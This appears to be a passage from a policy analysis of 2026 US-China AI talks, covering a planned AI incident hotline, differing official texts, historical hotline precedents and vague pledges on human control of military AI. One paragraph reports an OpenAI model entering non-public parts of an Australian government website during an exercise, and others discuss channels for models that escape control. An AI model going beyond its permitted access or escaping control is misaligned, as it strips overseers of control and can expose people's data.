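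Four months later, just before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for economic talks, and the two teams also discussed AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the countries' first dialogue on AI. That overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva, unless the ministry was counting only talks under the new arrangement.

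Trade officials had thus taken over from the diplomats and security officials of 2024. This helps because Bessent and He meet regularly and can speak for their presidents, whereas American veterans of the earlier talks complained that the Chinese delegates had no authority to bargain. But the change also ties AI to tariffs and chip sales, which Thorbecke wanted to keep out of the dialogue, so a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks.

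Trump showed little interest in limits that week. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote on 24 September, referring to the Department of Justice. Roytburg reports that a day earlier, Dario Amodei had asked the UN Security Council for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Washington and Beijing took up only the alert system, in a two-country version.

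### Two versions of the September agreement

Each government published its own description of what Trump and Xi agreed to. The American wording below comes from Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
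|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

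The texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording. The obvious difference is what they call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the U.S. formulation", which does not commit China to using the term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

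This probably makes no difference while Trump is president, because he uses the new term for all AI. If a later administration went back to the usual, narrower meaning of superintelligence, it could argue that a chatbot that hacked a hospital was not an SI incident and that Washington had no duty to report it. The September texts contain no definitions, which arms control treaties usually include for their main terms to prevent this kind of dispute.

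The agreement committed the two governments to meet again and to set up a communication channel. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Beijing listed AI seventh among eight results.

Xinhua also reported that the two armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter for AI too, because if an autonomous drone fired by mistake, military commanders would need to talk to each other long before Treasury Department officials learned of it.

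### What a hotline can do

People have compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before that line existed, during the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's most important letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its cables home through a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect their capitals by teleprinter. The line was never a telephone, because they wanted written messages that translators could work on carefully, and they wanted nobody to react to a tone of voice. Operators sent test messages around the clock to make sure it worked.

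The hotline's first serious use came in the Six-Day War of 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier to help. Soviet officers watching those planes could have concluded that America was joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to explain where the planes were going and why, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, passed the message on to Egypt. An AI channel would similarly let one side explain an alarming event before the other drew the wrong conclusion.

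Leaders could still lie over the hotline between Washington and Moscow. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used it to protest, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, who had just killed its leader.

Washington and Moscow later added rules about what to report. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchanged notifications in fixed formats at any hour. The September AI agreement does not yet have an equivalent of the 1971 promise, because neither Washington nor Beijing has listed the events that would require a message.

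### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States already has several hotlines to China, including one between the presidents since 1998 and one between the defence ministries since 2008. They have often failed when Americans most wanted to use them. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official. After the balloon incident of 2023, Beijing said it had refused the American defence secretary's call because Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

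Poor equipment was not the problem in either case. A Chinese officer who picks up the phone may have no authority to say anything until the party leadership has met. Silence can also be deliberate, as Weisiger's argument about showing resolve suggests. Some Chinese officials object to crisis lines in principle, comparing them to seat belts for a speeding driver. In their view, the lines make it safer for American ships and planes to operate close to China, when Beijing would prefer they stay away.

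The last objection applies less to AI than to American patrols, because Beijing has its own reasons to want a warning about a runaway model. It would be harder for a government to call and admit that its own side had lost control of something. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for almost three days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and it acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation.

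Chernobyl also shows that governments can agree on a reporting rule quickly when they want one. Within five months of the accident, they adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident if radioactive material may cross a border and affect safety there. A government that conceals such an accident can expect other countries to detect the radiation. It could more easily hope to conceal its role in an AI accident, because others might not find out where the system came from.

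### Who would send an alert, and about what?

By mid-November, neither government had named the people who would run the channel, defined an incident or said what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

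The two sides also seem to have different triggers in mind. The American proposal in New York covered AI incidents that threaten national security. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What the November AI Dialogue Will Discuss) describes a channel for cases in which a model escapes or people lose control of it. It says the two countries should settle which events they must report, how fast, what information they must share and what happens if one fails to report.

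An incident in June 2026 shows why the choice matters. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Under the American trigger, Washington could reasonably have told Beijing nothing, since the incident hardly threatened anyone's security. The Chinese trigger might have required a report, because the model had gone where its developer did not intend. Such a low threshold would produce useful experience with minor failures, but it would also oblige American companies to tell a rival, through their government, about every embarrassing weakness in their models.

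Companies also complicate the staffing. In a nuclear accident the government usually controls the weapon, but the first people to notice a runaway model would probably work for a private lab. They would have to tell their managers, who would have to tell an official, who would then decide whether the event qualified. The American official might work in the Treasury, the White House or the Commerce Department, which tests AI models. On the Chinese side, at least six bodies have taken part in AI talks since 2024. A model can copy itself in minutes, so a channel that opens only after two bureaucracies have agreed on the facts would often open too late to contain it, though it might still open in time to prevent retaliation.

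A slow channel could even do harm. Suppose an AI system operating from China attacks American power companies. Before hearing from Beijing, Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that a model got out of control and an 80% chance that the Chinese government ordered the attack. Suppose also that Beijing would report four out of five real accidents in time, and would falsely claim an accident after a quarter of its deliberate attacks. In 100 such cases, Washington would get 16 true warnings and 20 false ones, so a warning would raise the chance of an accident from 20% to 44%. Only four of the other 64 cases would be accidents, so silence would lower the chance to about 6%. An honest Chinese government that was too disorganised to report an accident in time would therefore look guiltier than if the channel had never existed. The same would be true of an American government that called Beijing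 too late.

More detail in each message would make a false story harder to maintain, because the story would have to include technical evidence. But logs that prove an incident was an accident could reveal how the model works and how to break into it. Kyle Chan suggests starting with technical information that exposes nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had outlined his hopes for the AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, besides the incident channel, he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in charge. Yuyuan Tantian's agenda covered incidents too, but also called for common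 grades of risk and a larger role for other countries. Kratsios had ruled out something close to the last item.

On Monday of that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip that China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The summit still went ahead, but the timing of the restrictions suggests that Washington felt no need to reward China for talking about safety. Chinese officials who suspect that safety talks are a form of containment will have noticed.

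In Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on super intelligence but described no safety mechanism.

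The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military AI, and he listed this among the main achievements of the trip. But he described the promise in three ways that amount to three different rules.

| Bessent's words | What the rule would allow |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Almost no autonomous weapons, and perhaps not even the ship-defence guns that both navies already use, which can fire at incoming missiles automatically |
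| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Small autonomous attacks, such as a single drone choosing its target |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Any operation that a human starts, even if machines choose every target afterwards |

The first rule would be a severe limit. The third would require almost nothing new of the United States, because Pentagon policy already calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers a person who approves a list of targets every few seconds.

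China's official account does not confirm any of these versions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal rather than an agreement, and does not mention military AI. The only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The joint text that Trump, Xi and Putin issued the same day, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

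Xi may have agreed with Trump in private and left it out of the public account. Bessent may also have taken Xi's usual phrase about human control and given it a military meaning. The 2024 nuclear statement is much firmer evidence of an agreement, because Beijing published it too. By late November, neither government had explained how the new pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

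It would be very hard to check whether a person or a program chose a missile's target, because the missile looks the same in flight either way. The evidence would be in the attacker's command records, which are among the last things any military would show a rival. The Chinese and American armed forces could explain their general procedures to each other, which might calm some fears, but neither could verify what the other did in a war.

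It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November, as promised in the September texts. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a date, and Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention the dialogue. Officials may have met quietly, or counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the dialogue.

### How much any of it binds

In the table below, each result appears with its place on the ladder of agreement types.

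| Result | Kind of agreement | What it requires | Any way to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks | Nothing after the meeting | Not needed |
| Lima, November 2024 | Limit on use | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks | Opening a dialogue | Yes, if both announce the meetings |
| New York, September 2026 | Talks | Nothing | Not needed |
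| Washington, September 2026: dialogue | Talks | Another exchange by the end of November | Yes, if both announce it |
| Washington, September 2026: incident channel | Confidence-building measure | Setting up a line, with no stated duty to use it | Partly, through test messages |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Limit on use, if China confirms it | Some human role in major military action | No |

The two governments have not agreed to limit how they build AI and are not close to a verified pause. Even their 2015 promise on commercial hacking was more specific than what they have agreed on AI, since it named a forbidden act and required regular meetings to review complaints.

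This record still offers some evidence against fatalism. The former official who said there was no deal to be had on AI was wrong if an incident channel counts as a deal. The contacts also restarted after a two-year gap and a change of president. Trump and Xi met as planned three days after new chip restrictions, although Beijing had suspended whole sets of talks over less in the past. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing.

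Fatalists reply that two governments determined to race would have agreed to all of this. By Kydd's test, the promises are uninformative because a hostile state would lose almost nothing by making them. Kevin Allison had already allowed for a working group or a hotline without changing his verdict. The survival of the talks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both presidents wanted the meetings for the sake of trade and AI was a minor item.

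A hotline can be useful even if it does not prove good intentions. Johnson and Kosygin distrusted each other in 1967, but the hotline still helped. The value of the AI channel depends on whether someone answers it and whether both sides know what to report, and neither is settled.

It is harder to say whether small steps lead to larger ones. The Moscow hotline agreement came less than two months before the test ban treaty, and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents came the year before SALT I. But in both cases the superpowers were already negotiating the larger treaty, so the small agreement may have been a by-product. Washington and Beijing have had a presidential hotline since 1998, and no arms limits have followed from it. Many Chinese experts do not expect a leap to a larger agreement. One at Tsinghua University, quoted in *China, US launch AI dialogue*, calls a sweeping framework unrealistic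 and prefers narrow work such as holding joint exercises, comparing safety tests and reporting incidents.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Trade will probably dominate because the tariff truce lasts only until 10 January, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports, so wider rules are unlikely. The two presidents could still name the officials who will run the incident channel, publish a short list of events that require a call, and send a test message. Beijing could also put the military pledge in writing. None of these steps would slow either country's AI development, so if the governments cannot manage them, they are unlikely to manage anything harder.
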